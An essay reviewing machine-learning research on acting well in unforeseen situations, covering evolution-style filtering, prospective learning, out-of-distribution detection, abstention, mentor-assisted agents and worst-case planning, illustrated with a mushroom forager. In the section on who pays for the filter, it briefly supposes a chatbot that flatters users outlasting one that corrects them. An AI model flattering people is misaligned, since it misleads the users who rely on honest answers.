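- Lineages have to persist, and no time limit applies to the test. Trilobites flourished for over 200 million years before better-adapted animals, such as early jawed fish, drove them into decline.
- New ways of living keep appearing, so there are always many different bets on what the future will be like.
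- Each species' adaptations create new situations for others. Tall trees, for example, gave giraffes high branches to feed on.
- Almost anything about an organism can change, including its body plan and the way it learns.

Lehman and colleagues' leading example is the zebra mussel. In the late 1980s, the mussels travelled from Europe to the North American Great Lakes in ships' ballast tanks. They spread quickly, outcompeted native species and clogged water intake pipes. None of their ancestors had lived in those lakes, and Lehman and colleagues think today's driving policies could hardly match such out-of-distribution robustness.

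The mussels' success in the lakes is more impressive the more the lakes differed from their original waters in ways that matter to a mussel. Both had fresh water, plankton and hard surfaces to cling to. The species had also spread from the region around the Black and Caspian Seas through much of western Europe before it crossed the Atlantic. Its success may therefore resemble that of a car that has driven in several countries and adapts easily to one more.

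### Counting the failures

People noticed the zebra mussels because they blocked pipes, but nobody noticed the species that died in the same tanks. According to the tens rule, a rough estimate that the ecologists Mark Williamson and Alastair Fitter discussed in 1996, about one in ten introduced species establishes itself and about one in ten of those becomes a pest. The rates vary greatly. Jonathan Jeschke and David Strayer found in 2005 that about half of the vertebrates introduced between Europe and North America became established, though people had often chosen those animals and released them where they could be expected to survive. Palaeontologists commonly estimate that more than 99% of all species that have ever lived are extinct.

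Comparing a successful invader with a typical driving policy is therefore unfair. If a company sent a thousand different driving policies to Britain and ten drove well, we would not conclude that driving policies cope well with new countries.

Lehman and colleagues argue that evolution as a whole tends to favour robust organisms, not that every organism is robust. It does so by eliminating bad bets, along with some unlucky ones. They point out that life would probably survive even a full-scale nuclear war. But a process can be robust even when most of its products are not, and someone who buys a self-driving car needs that particular car to cope with unforeseen situations.

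The argument also works only if survivors are better prepared for the next surprise than newcomers are. Lehman and colleagues appeal to the Lindy effect, the idea that an adaptable solution that has lasted a long time is more likely than an untested one to keep lasting. To see when this holds, suppose that half of the villages have cautious customs and a 90% chance of surviving each new mushroom, while the other half have reckless customs and a 50% chance.

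| | Cautious villages | Reckless villages | Average chance of surviving the next mushroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 500 | 500 | 70% |
| After five new mushrooms | about 295 | about 16 | 88% |

The filter works here because the villages differ in a lasting way that affects their survival. If every village had a 70% chance of surviving each mushroom, whatever its custom, about 168 would remain after five. They would all have perfect records, but each would still have a 70% chance of surviving the sixth.

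The filter also depends on the next surprise resembling the earlier ones in some relevant way, so waiting for time to pass does not avoid the problem of induction. In a famine that leaves only unfamiliar mushrooms to eat, the cautious villages may be the ones that die out. In the extreme case, illustrated by Ebtekar and colleagues' imaginary creatures, three days of correct answers gave the survivors no advantage on the fourth.

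It is unclear from fossils whether lineages that have lasted longer are better at handling surprises. The biologist Leigh Van Valen reported in 1973 that, within many groups of organisms, the chance of extinction hardly depended on how long a lineage had already lasted. He suggested that a species must keep adapting just to hold its place, because its competitors and predators keep adapting too. Later studies of marine fossils found that older genera were somewhat less likely to die out, but older genera also tend to live in more places, which may protect them whether or not they are good at handling surprises.

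Lehman and colleagues are careful on this point. They compare a lineage to a scientific hypothesis, which new evidence may refute however many tests it has passed, and say only that "perhaps" someone could usefully formalise the Lindy effect.

### Who pays for the filter, and what it selects

In the village example, 689 of the thousand villages disappear before the average chance of survival rises from 70% to 88%. Nothing limits such losses in nature, but a car company can accept only so many, and so can the other people on the road.

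The failures would do much less harm in simulation, and Lehman and colleagues mostly propose simulated ones. One suggestion is to train many different policies that all do well in ordinary conditions, then eliminate those that fail on unusual test cases written by people or language models. Another is to order language models' training data by date, so that competing models encounter each period's new topics in turn, and eliminate the weaker ones. A third is artificial life, in which simulated creatures compete and evolve in a shared world.

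The date-ordered data have a clear advantage because they contain surprises that nobody designed for the test. Hand-written cases are less of a departure because somebody still has to think of them, but a policy that never trained on them cannot have memorised the answers. Lehman and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how to build an artificial-life simulation that keeps producing innovations for very long. They also say they are not recommending ordinary evolutionary algorithms, which usually search for the best solution to a fixed problem and soon lose their diversity.

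A larger difficulty is that an agent can survive without behaving well. Zebra mussels survived natural selection but became a nuisance. A car that never leaves the garage will outlast one that drives people to work, and a chatbot that flatters its users may stay in use longer than one that corrects them.

Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, agree with Lehman and colleagues about the value of evolution's search for novelty, but their account makes this gap easier to see. They describe survival as a minimal criterion, which each organism either meets or fails, with no ranking among those that meet it. Grass and grasshoppers both persist, and it makes no sense to ask which is the better solution. This may describe nature well, but a designer has to choose between two policies that both survive.

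A designer may still want limits of this kind. Suppose the forager accepts a risk of death of at most 1% per season. A distant wood carries a risk of 2%, so he must not go there. But if he tosses a coin and stays at home on heads, his risk is 1%, which is allowed. An agent that maximises expected reward has no use for the coin toss, because if going is worth more than staying, it is also worth more than doing each half the time. Hamidi and Deacon conclude that no single reward, maximised on average, can represent a goal like this. The standard objective therefore leaves out some behaviour that a designer may want, but a designer cannot learn from evolution where to set the limit.

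A designer can replace survival with another test, such as delivering passengers safely. The filter then selects for something people want, but they must first say what they want and be able to recognise it in situations nobody foresaw.

### When the labels alternate

If the world changes in a regular way, mathematics can do more than evolution's example. De Silva, Ramesh and colleagues (2024), in *Prospective Learning*, replace the fixed source of examples with a stochastic process, a random sequence whose probabilities may change over time. After seeing the data up to time t, the learner chooses a predictor for every later moment, h = (hₜ₊₁, hₜ₊₂, …). It tries to minimise its prospective risk,

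Rₜ(h) = E[lim sup (1/τ) Σ ℓ(s, hₛ(Xₛ), Yₛ) | data up to t],

where the sum runs from s = t + 1 to t + τ, and τ grows without limit. Xₛ is the input at time s, Yₛ is the correct label, and ℓ is the penalty for a wrong prediction. In words, the prospective risk is the average error the learner should expect over the whole future, given what it has seen so far.

One of their examples shows why a learner can need to take time into account. Suppose a mushroom is poisonous with probability 20% in odd-numbered weeks and 80% in even-numbered weeks. A forager who ignores the date finds it poisonous half the time, so he is wrong half the time whether he always predicts "safe" or always predicts "poisonous", and more records would not help him. A forager who predicts "safe" in odd weeks and "poisonous" in even weeks is wrong only 20% of the time, which is the best anyone can do.

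He doesn't need to know about odd and even weeks beforehand. In one variant, De Silva and colleagues instead gave the learner a statistical test for changes in the data. The learner still approached the lowest possible error, though it needed more examples.

The image experiments used neural networks that received the time as an extra input. The images came from standard collections of handwritten digits and small photographs, and the rule for labelling them changed every ten steps in a repeating cycle of four tasks. These networks learned to predict well throughout the cycle. Methods that updated a network as new data arrived, but didn't give it the time, did far worse because the network adjusted only after each change, even when the same change had happened a hundred times before.

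De Silva and colleagues also prove that a suitable learner will come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible prospective risk. The theorem has three main assumptions:

- The true process belongs to a finite family of processes.
- The learner considers a growing collection of prediction rules, which eventually includes rules about as good as the best possible.
- For every rule in the collection, its average error on past data becomes a reliable guide to its average error in the future.

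The theorem depends most on the last assumption. If there has never been a frost, a rule's record in mild weather is no guide to how well it will do after one. The theorem therefore covers worlds that change according to a pattern that can be learned from the data, but not worlds where an unprecedented event breaks the pattern.

Some regular processes are also impossible to predict far ahead. In another example from De Silva and colleagues, a label switches between 0 and 1 with a probability of 90% at each step. The next label is easy to guess, but small uncertainties build up until labels in the distant future are about equally likely to be 0 or 1. Averaged over the whole future, even the best learner is wrong half the time. To make the problem worthwhile, De Silva and colleagues discount later errors, and with γ = 0.9 the lowest possible risk falls to 0.357. Lehman and colleagues criticise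 discounting, but there is a good reason for it here, because some of the future is too uncertain to plan for.

The way time is encoded in a network's input also builds in an assumption about how the world changes. *Prospective Learning in Retrospect* (Bai, Shuai and colleagues, 2025) compared sine and cosine waves, which repeat, with powers of the time t, which keep growing. The waves worked best when two tasks alternated, a setting in which the network that used powers did not perform well. The powers worked best when the task drifted steadily in one direction.

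Goodman's riddle becomes a practical problem once a network receives the date as an input. A network with no information about time cannot represent the rule "green until the end of the year, and blue afterwards". Once it has the date, that rule becomes one of the many that fit everything seen so far. How the date is encoded helps to determine which of these rules the network learns. Including time gives the learner more possible rules, so it needs a stronger inductive bias to choose among them.

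The method also extends to agents that act. In *Optimal Control of the Future via Prospective Learning with Control*, Bai, Acharyya and colleagues (2025) placed a simulated forager on a track of seven cells with two food patches three cells apart. Each patch refills every ten steps, five steps after the other, and its food then dwindles. A forager that sets off only when food appears arrives late, so it has to leave beforehand. It also has to learn in a single continuous run, without resets. After a period of almost random wandering, their agent learned to predict the reward at each place and time, and chose its moves by comparing possible paths. Common reinforcement-learning algorithms either failed to reach the best policy or took orders of magnitude longer, even when modified to take time into account.

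This experiment addresses two of the problems that Lehman and colleagues criticise, episodes that are isolated from one another and data without dates. But the food follows one timetable throughout, and the forager's actions don't affect it. An agent can learn this timetable and still not know what to do when a third patch appears.

Of the attempts to include time, prospective learning comes closest to describing the behaviour we want, because it defines the best predictions for every future moment. It can do this because someone has already chosen the penalty for each mistake and assumed that the future follows from the past in a learnable way.

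### Agents that never stop learning

*A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) defines a problem as continual if the best agents never stop learning. Abel and colleagues first choose a set of basic behaviours, which they call a basis. They describe any agent as switching between members of a basis in response to its experience, and the agent stops learning if at some point it adopts one of these behaviours for good.

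If the basis contains only "go to the left patch" and "go to the right patch", the best forager on the track keeps switching between them, so it never stops learning and the problem is continual. If we add a third behaviour, "follow the timetable", the same forager making the same moves has adopted one behaviour for good, and the problem is no longer continual. Whether an agent is still learning therefore depends partly on the basis we use to describe it, and Abel and colleagues stress that there are infinitely many to choose from.

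Their definition relies on somebody to supply the reward function that sets the agent's goals, and it allows almost any measure of performance. *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) uses this freedom to add risk, treating the original measure as the special case in which the agent is indifferent to risk. Both versions identify problems in which an agent should keep changing, but someone still has to decide which risks are worth taking and which changes are improvements.

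In 2024, Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton gave a different reason why an agent should never stop learning, which they call the big world hypothesis. They argue that in many problems the world is so much larger than the agent that the agent could not store the best response to everything, even with unlimited data. Suppose a forager can remember fifty kinds of mushroom and travels through a country with five thousand. He does best to learn the kinds around him and forget those he has left behind. The world seems to him to keep changing, even though the mushrooms stay the same.

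If they are right, a small agent in a large world meets new situations all the time even if that world never changes, whereas Lehman and colleagues' claim might suggest that new situations require an evolving world. The hypothesis is a good reason to keep learning and to use limited memory for what matters now. But the forager can't use it to decide what to do when he arrives in a new valley, before he has learned anything about its mushrooms.

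*When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns* (2025) uses a "Markov decision process with growing awareness", in which an agent can arrive in a state that it did not know existed. The agent then extends its estimates of future reward to the new state, starting from a value meant to carry no information and improving it through experience. The paper proves that the total regret is competitive with that of methods that never meet an unknown state.

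This is a definite rule for unforeseen situations, and it needs no model of where new states come from. But no starting value is neutral. If the forager gives a new mushroom the average value of those he knows, and most of those are good to eat, he'll eat it. The rule's guarantee, like the one for Solomonoff's prior, also limits only a total, so it allows early disasters that could kill the forager.

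### Novelty for whom?

Open-endedness research aims to build systems that keep producing new things, which could supply the surprises that a filter needs. Endless novelty alone is easy to produce and not worth much, since a television showing random static never repeats a picture. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, exclude such cases by defining open-endedness for a particular observer. The system produces a sequence of artefacts, such as designs, proofs or game-playing policies. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting artefact T after seeing the first t. The system is open-ended if it meets two conditions:

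- It is novel. For every t and every later T, there is a still later artefact T′ whose expected error ℓ(t, T′) is greater than ℓ(t, T).
- It is learnable. Seeing more of the sequence before T always reduces the expected error in predicting T.

Television static fails the test of novelty, because the observer soon learns that it is random and then has nothing more to learn. If someone keeps switching the television to arbitrary new channels, the sequence fails the test of learnability, because the observer can't use earlier channels to predict the next. A series of aircraft designs might pass both tests for an engineering student but not for a mouse, which could never learn the principles behind them.

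The observer's measure of error determines which features count as interesting, but interesting things need not be good. For a toxicologist, a sequence of ever more ingenious poisons could be open-ended. Hughes and colleagues recognise this, and say that how to steer a system towards an objective while keeping it open-ended is an unsolved problem. Their definition describes a kind of change, but the people steering the system must decide which changes they want.

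Novelty also levels off in existing systems. Hughes and colleagues discuss AdA, an agent that practised in a simulated world with 25 billion possible tasks and learned to handle more and more tasks that its developers had held back. Its novelty began to level off after about a month of training. Another system, POET, evolves obstacle courses together with the agents that tackle them. It can produce agents for courses too hard to learn directly, because skills from one course help on another, but its novelty must also level off once its agents can cross every terrain the program can describe. Lehman and colleagues accept that such methods have improved out-of-distribution performance, though not when the new situation differed in kind.

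Testing for differences in kind would require a game whose rules change during play. In *Games of Knightian Uncertainty as AGI testbeds*, Samothrakis, Soemers and Machlanski (2024) imagine a chess match in which the rook suddenly starts to move like a bishop. They propose training agents on chess, then testing them first on variants with new pieces or boards, and later on poker or backgammon after only five to ten demonstration games. The paper reports no trials of this design. Even in these tests, the agent would know that it should try to win.

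*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing diversify-and-filter. It uses Core War, a game in which small programs share a computer's memory and try to crash one another. In each round, a language model evolves a new program to beat all the earlier ones. Over many rounds, the programs also became better at fighting human-written programs that had played no part in the process. This supports the idea that opponents who keep adapting can prepare an agent for opponents it has never met. But programs from separate runs came to behave more alike, which would leave fewer distinct strategies to choose from when the rules change.

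## How can an agent act well in a situation nobody foresaw?

The forager can decide how to treat a mushroom he does not recognise, even though nobody can tell him which mushrooms will appear next year. Lehman and colleagues define robustness to Knightian uncertainty as the capacity to succeed, or at least fail gracefully, in situations that nobody could have foreseen. To fail gracefully, an agent may only need to notice that something is unfamiliar and then leave it alone, ask for help or choose the action that can do least harm. A designer can plan for this without describing the new situation, provided that the agent can tell when a situation is new and has a safe alternative.

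### The mushroom decision

Suppose a meal is worth 1 to the forager, leaving a mushroom is worth 0 and dying costs 1,000. If p is the probability that the mushroom is safe, eating it has an expected value of

p × 1 − (1 − p) × 1,000.

This is positive only if p is above 1,000/1,001, or about 99.9%. So he can think a mushroom is very probably safe and still be right to leave it.

Experience can justify confidence in a familiar kind of food. If nobody has fallen ill in n meals of it, a common statistical rule puts the risk per meal below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. It takes about 3,000 safe meals to bring this limit down to 1 in 1,000. For a new kind of food, n is zero, so the rule gives no useful limit on the risk.

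A neural network would report a confidence anyway. A typical classifier gives the input x a score z_c for each class c, then converts the scores into probabilities:

p(c|x) = exp(z_c) / Σ exp(z_j), summed over all the classes j.

These probabilities always add up to 1 over the classes in the training data, so the network can't assign any probability to "none of these". Suppose the classes are "edible" and "deadly", and the edible score minus the deadly score is proportional to the thickness of the cap. For a familiar edible kind the difference is 4, so the network is 98.2% confident that it is edible. For an unknown kind with a cap twice as thick, the difference is 8 and the confidence is 99.97%. Under the 99.9% rule, the forager would leave the familiar mushroom and eat the unknown one.

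Mundt, Hong and colleagues (2020), in *A Wholistic View of Continual Learning with Deep Neural Networks*, note that researchers have known for decades that networks can give meaningless predictions on unknown inputs, often with high confidence. Engineers can adjust a network that classifies mushrooms so that 99.9% of those it rates 99.9% likely to be safe really are safe. But they adjust it using mushrooms they already have, so the adjustment doesn't justify the network's confidence about a new kind.

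### How often something new turns up

The forager can estimate how often he will meet a new species without knowing anything about the species he has missed. The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. If N is the number of mushrooms he has picked and N₁ is the number of species he has seen exactly once, then

P(the next mushroom is a new species) ≈ N₁/N.

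If he has picked 200 mushrooms and six species appear only once among them, the estimate is 6/200, or 3%.

To see why this works, we can imagine that he picked the same 200 mushrooms in a random order. The last one would be new to him only if no other mushroom in the basket belonged to its species. That is true of six of the 200, so the last mushroom has a 3% chance of being new, and the next should have about the same chance.

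A cautious person could use this estimate to decide how much probability to reserve for things they have not thought of. But it assumes that the next mushroom comes from the same source as the others, so it no longer applies if he walks into another valley or somebody releases a newly bred variety. It also estimates only how often new species appear. He still has to judge how dangerous they tend to be and recognise one when he picks it.

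### Recognising a new kind

Researchers test recognition by hiding some classes of a dataset during training. In open-set recognition, the system must classify new examples of the familiar classes and reject examples of the hidden ones. *Open-world Machine Learning* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) reviews the methods. Most compute a familiarity score for each input and reject anything below a threshold. The simplest score is the network's highest class probability, which can be misleadingly high, as the thick-capped mushroom showed. Another score measures how far the input is from its nearest training examples in the network's internal representation.

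In outlier exposure, researchers also train the network on unrelated examples, rewarding it for assigning equal probability to every known class on those examples. Networks trained this way can also detect kinds of outlier they weren't trained on. But Zhu and colleagues report that such methods often make it harder to catch mistakes on familiar classes. Outliers are also harder to detect when they resemble familiar examples. This is a problem for a forager, who is most tempted to eat new mushrooms when they resemble edible kinds.

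The usual measure of a detector is the probability that it gives a familiar example a higher familiarity score than a new one. This measure does not reflect how serious the detector's mistakes are. Suppose 3% of the mushrooms in a wood are new to the forager and a third of these are deadly, while all the familiar ones are edible. He eats whatever the detector does not flag. The table shows the average result for 1,000 mushrooms.

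| Detector setting | New mushrooms flagged | Familiar mushrooms flagged | Edible mushrooms eaten | Deadly mushrooms eaten | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 90% | 10% | 875 | 1 | −125 |
| Strict | 99% | 30% | 679.2 | 0.1 | +579.2 |

With the lenient setting, the detector catches nine in ten new mushrooms, but he would still do better to eat nothing. The strict setting wastes three times as many familiar mushrooms but is well worth using.

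Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extend their 2022 work on whether any method can learn to detect new inputs reliably. Let D_in be the distribution of familiar inputs, D_out that of new ones, and π the unknown share of new inputs. The system faces the mixture

(1 − π)D_in + πD_out,

but its training examples come only from D_in. Fang and colleagues call detection learnable if one algorithm, given enough examples, gets as close as we like to the best available classifier for every mixture under consideration.

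A classifier provably cannot always learn to tell new inputs from familiar ones if the two can overlap without restriction. Suppose a new deadly mushroom looks identical to a familiar edible one in photographs. To make the fewest mistakes, the classifier should label these photographs with whichever kind is more common. It cannot learn which that is from its training photographs, because they show only the edible kind.

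Fang and colleagues prove that when overlap is ruled out, detection is learnable for ordinary fully connected networks if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are so many possible images that the result offers little practical reassurance. The theory is more encouraging when new images clearly differ from familiar ones in both content and style. Fang and colleagues conclude that we should not expect one detection algorithm to work everywhere, much as Lehman and colleagues doubted that any one heuristic would.

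Part of this pessimism comes from requiring the same number of training examples to be enough in every case. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) show in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that several of the negative results become positive if the number can vary from case to case. This is an improvement, but if the number depends on facts the forager does not know, he cannot tell whether he has seen enough mushrooms.

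### Which changes matter?

Almost every mushroom is new in some respect, so a detector that flagged every difference would leave the forager with little to eat. He needs one that flags only the differences relevant to safety. Some experiments with games show that the size of a difference can be a poor guide to its relevance.

In *Characterizing Robustness of Strategies to Novelty in Zero-Sum Open Worlds*, Kejriwal, Thomas and Li (2026) changed the rules of two games while the players kept their old strategies. One was the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each player earns more in any single round by defecting, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Kejriwal and colleagues ran tournaments between 30 strategies under 20 altered payoff tables. Multiplying every payoff by 100 took the numbers far outside their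 usual range but had no effect on the results. The more cooperative strategies did much better under another table, which gave the highest payoff to a player who cooperated while the opponent defected.

The average scores of 27 of the 30 strategies changed significantly, at the 99% confidence level. Kejriwal and colleagues take this as evidence that fixed strategies are fragile. However, the two players' scores in each match add up to 1, so when a change lowers one strategy's score, it raises another's. The experiment shows that new rules reorder the strategies, but it could not have shown that they make them worse on average.

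The other game was two-player poker, with ten strategies and five rule changes, such as reordering the ranks of the hands or making the players swap cards. The strategy that chose its actions at random had the highest average score under the new rules. Kejriwal and colleagues suggest that a rule change does little to disrupt a player that follows no pattern. The random player had also been strong before the changes, leaving one of the more elaborate strategies with only 24% of the money. So a high score after a change may reflect weak opponents rather than an ability to cope with surprises.

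### Refusing to answer

An agent that can't tell exactly which inputs are new may still be able to tell where its training leaves the answer open. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, use this idea to limit a classifier's errors on any test inputs whatever, even ones that an adversary chooses after studying the classifier. Their method, Rejectron, needs labelled training examples and a batch of unlabelled test examples. It works as follows:

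1. Train a classifier h on the labelled examples.
2. Search the same family of rules for another classifier that agrees with h on the training examples but disagrees with it on many of the test examples.
3. Refuse to classify any input on which the two disagree.
4. Repeat the search on the remaining inputs until no such classifier disagrees with h on more than a small share of the test examples.

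For example, suppose the forager has learned "deadly if it has a ring", and the batch contains many mushrooms with only a ring or only spots. The rule "deadly if it has spots" also fits everything he knows but gives the opposite answer for these mushrooms, so he refuses them all. He can still eat the familiar edible kinds, because both rules classify them as edible.

This limits errors if the true rule belongs to the family. The true rule and h both agree with the training examples. If h were wrong about many of the remaining test examples, the true rule would disagree with h on them, and the search would not have stopped.

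Let P be the distribution of the training examples and Q that of the test examples. With n examples from each, and with probability at least 1 − δ, Rejectron wrongly classifies at most a share 2ε of inputs from Q and refuses at most a share ε of inputs from P, where

ε = √(8d ln(2n) / n) + 8 ln(16/δ) / n.

Here d measures the complexity of the family of rules as the largest number of inputs to which the rules can assign labels in every possible way. For rules of the form "edible if the cap is between a and b centimetres wide", d = 2. With a million examples and δ = 1%, the limit on errors is about 3%. To lower it to 0.1%, the forager would need about 1.4 billion examples. The actual error rate may be far below this limit, but Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some families of rules, no method can reduce errors and refusals together faster than √(d/n).

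The guarantee limits refusals only on the old distribution. A simple limit for the new one is the old refusal rate plus the total variation distance between P and Q, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. This limit can be quite loose. If the forager refuses 2% of mushrooms at home and the distance between the two woods' distributions is 0.3, he will refuse at most 32% in the new wood. If nothing in the new wood could have come from the old one, the distance is 1 and he may refuse everything. *Beyond Perturbations* was the first work to give guarantees of this kind for arbitrary families of limited complexity, according to *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021).

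Goldwasser and colleagues also assume that the true rule stays the same. If frost makes every mushroom deadly but changes nothing the forager can observe, the guarantee fails. The guarantee also requires the unlabelled batch. In their example, lung scans from patients with a new disease each look normal alone but form a suspicious cluster together. A forager who must decide about each mushroom immediately after picking it has no batch to compare it with.

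In one experiment, they trained classifiers on eight lower-case letters and mixed capitals into the test. A simple version of their approach, which needs no labels, rejected mostly capitals and was accurate on the rest. SelectiveNet, an existing method that selects what to reject without using the test batch, also did well, with an error rate of 0.81%. In a harder test, an adversary found one misclassified example of each letter and added 3,000 slightly altered copies of it. SelectiveNet's error rate rose to 76.78%, while their approach could detect and reject the unusual cluster of near-identical images.

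### Asking for help

An agent can hand the decision to someone else instead of refusing. Zhu and colleagues recommend that a medical system pass a case to a doctor when its confidence is low. But an agent that always asks is useless, so it has to learn when it can stop asking.

Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter described an idealised agent of this kind in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020). It considers many models of the world and has a mentor, who may be a person or a policy that is already known to be safe. At each step, roughly, it does the following:

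1. It keeps its most probable models until they account for a chosen share of its belief, such as 99%.
2. It finds the policy with the highest expected reward in the worst of these models.
3. If it estimates that the mentor would do better than this, it lets the mentor act and learns from the result.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually performs at least about as well as its mentor, and that the probability of asking for help falls towards zero. If the share in the first step is large enough, the agent also very probably avoids causing any event of a kind that has never happened before, even if the designers did not think to forbid it. This is because some of the models it keeps fit everything observed so far but predict a disaster after such an event. The trap environments that kept AIXI on a bad policy have much the same form, but this agent, unlike AIXI, has a mentor from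 whom it can learn that leaving such a policy is safe.

The guarantee assumes that the true world is among the agent's models. It also doesn't stop the mentor from causing a disaster. If the mentor starts eating a new kind of mushroom, the agent may learn to do the same.

Benjamin Plaut, Hanlin Zhu and Stuart Russell studied how an agent can avoid irreversible mistakes by asking a mentor for help in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024). If μₜ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at step t, the agent tries to maximise the product μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T, which is its chance of surviving all T steps. An agent that is 99.9% safe at each step has only about a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps. They show that, in general, an agent that doesn't keep asking for help at a constant rate is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually. But if the mentor's way of deciding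 is simple enough to learn in the usual sense, the agent can come close to the mentor's safety while asking less and less often.

This result also assumes that an answer about one input is nearly right for similar inputs. That assumption can fail for mushrooms. The death cap looks much like the edible paddy straw mushroom of South-East Asia, and people who learned to pick the edible kind there have died after eating death caps in Australia and the United States. An expert who moved with them might have made the same mistake, so a mentor with the same experience as the agent adds little protection. A mentor is more useful if they know the new place, or at least have the time and equipment to test the mushroom.

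The agent also has to ask for help before it makes a mistake. In a 2024 study, Tu Trinh, Plaut and others took a CoinRun agent that had learned to run to the right and let it ask a supervisor for help. This improved its performance, but methods that relied on the agent's internal state tended to ask only after it had passed the coin. The agent did not seem to represent the coin at all, so missing it gave the agent no reason to be uncertain.

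Many copies of an agent may also need help at once. In December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the streets. Waymo said that its cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm, and that a surge in these requests had caused delays.

### Planning for the worst

An agent with nobody to ask can still choose the action whose worst result is least bad. Infra-Bayesian agents do this under Knightian uncertainty, where they have no usable probabilities, and choose the action with the best average result where they do. Suppose the forager has two models, one in which the mushroom is safe and eating it is worth 1, and one in which it is deadly and eating it is worth −1,000. Leaving it is worth 0 in both. If he gives the deadly model a probability of 0.05%, eating is worth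 about 0.5 on average (0.9995 − 0.5), so he eats. If he can't justify any probability, he compares the worst results, −1,000 for eating and 0 for leaving, and leaves the mushroom.

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a small working version. The agent gives a policy with return f the value

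min over (λ, μ, b) of λE_μ[f] + b,

where μ is a probability distribution over possible histories and λ is its weight. The offset b keeps track of reward from possibilities that the agent's observations have since ruled out, so that its later choices stay consistent with its original plan. If there is only one such triple to begin with, the agent behaves like an ordinary Bayesian one.

In one test, the infra-Bayesian agent repeatedly chose between two slot machines. The first paid out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and an unknown process could change the probabilities before every turn. The agent compared the lowest values, 0.3 and 0.4, and always chose the second machine. It would have done so even if the first had paid more for a thousand turns. Aryal and colleagues argue that the agent is right not to learn from such a record,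 because an adversary could make the first machine look attractive and then lower its odds as soon as the agent switched.

The argument is sound if the odds can change in this way. But if they stay fixed at 0.7 and 0.4, the agent loses an average of 0.3 per turn for ever. The comparison with Bayesian agents also somewhat favoured the new method, because Aryal and colleagues gave those agents priors that put all the probability on one extreme combination of odds. They acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would have chosen the second machine too.

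In another test, one machine paid out with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but the agent did not know which was which. In "risky" worlds, the better machine was also a trap, because the agent sometimes lost 1,000 by choosing it. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to being in a risky world, but it did learn about the machines' odds.

| Share of worlds that were risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
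|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4.0% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 4.0% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 65.0% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

Caution prevented most of the catastrophes that a badly wrong prior would have caused, but in mostly safe worlds it made median regret about a hundred times higher. The median exaggerates this disadvantage because it doesn't reflect the Bayesian agent's rare catastrophes. At 1,000 points each and a rate of 1.5%, these lose the agent an average of about 15 points per run. In both settings, the infra-Bayesian agent was cautious about the trap because the researchers had included risky worlds in its set of possibilities. Without those worlds, it would have had no reason to avoid the better machine.

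### Relaxing as knowledge grows

Permanent caution is wasteful if the agent can find out what kind of world it is in. Ganguly and Křetínský (2026), in *Quantifying Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty*, propose an agent that becomes less cautious as its uncertainty falls. It holds a belief b over a finite list of types that its environment or opponent might be, and it measures its uncertainty by the entropy

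H(b) = −Σ b(z) ln b(z), summed over the types z.

H(b), the entropy of the agent's belief b about which type it faces, is 0.69 when two types are equally likely and 0.056 when one of them has a probability of 99%. The agent predicts what happens next by averaging over the types, then plans for the worst distribution within distance βH(b) of that prediction, where β sets the overall level of caution.

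The worst case an agent plans for depends on which distance it uses. Ganguly and Křetínský use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability one must move and how far. Another common measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is infinite if the worst case includes an outcome that the agent gave zero probability, so an agent that uses it never plans for such outcomes. In Ganguly and Křetínský's example, the predicted chance of falling off a cliff was zero and the expected value was 57.5. With the same limit on distance, the worst case was −3.4 under the Kullback–Leibler measure and −345 under the Wasserstein distance. An agent that uses the Wasserstein distance can therefore guard against an outcome it considers impossible, as long as the outcome is in its list of states.

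Their worked example is a bridge that the agent can sprint or crawl across. Crossing earns 100, sprinting costs 1 and crawling costs 20. If conditions are bad, sprinting leads to a fall, which costs 1,000. The agent crawls until it is about 98.3% confident that conditions are good, and then sprints. But an agent that simply maximised expected reward would switch at exactly the same point, since

−1 + 100p − 1,000(1 − p) = 80

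when p = 1,081/1,100, or about 98.3%. The extra caution lowers the estimated value of both actions equally, so in this example it does not affect the choice. Ganguly and Křetínský have not yet tested the method on a large scale.

A more serious problem is that entropy measures only uncertainty about the types on the list. Suppose the forager considers only two types of mushroom, "always safe" and "always deadly". After a hundred good meals he is almost certain that the mushroom is always safe, and his entropy is close to zero. If it is in fact poisonous only with wine, a type he never considered, he will be at his least cautious when he first drinks wine with it. Lehman and colleagues see a similar pattern in the mortgage crisis of 2007, when lenders assumed that defaults on risky loans could not become highly correlated and optimised as if they had contained the risk.

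### When doing nothing is dangerous

All these methods work best when the agent has a safe option. On an ordinary day, the forager can safely walk on. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a self-driving car should stop or slow down when it meets an unknown object, but a car that stops on a level crossing may be in more danger than one that keeps going.

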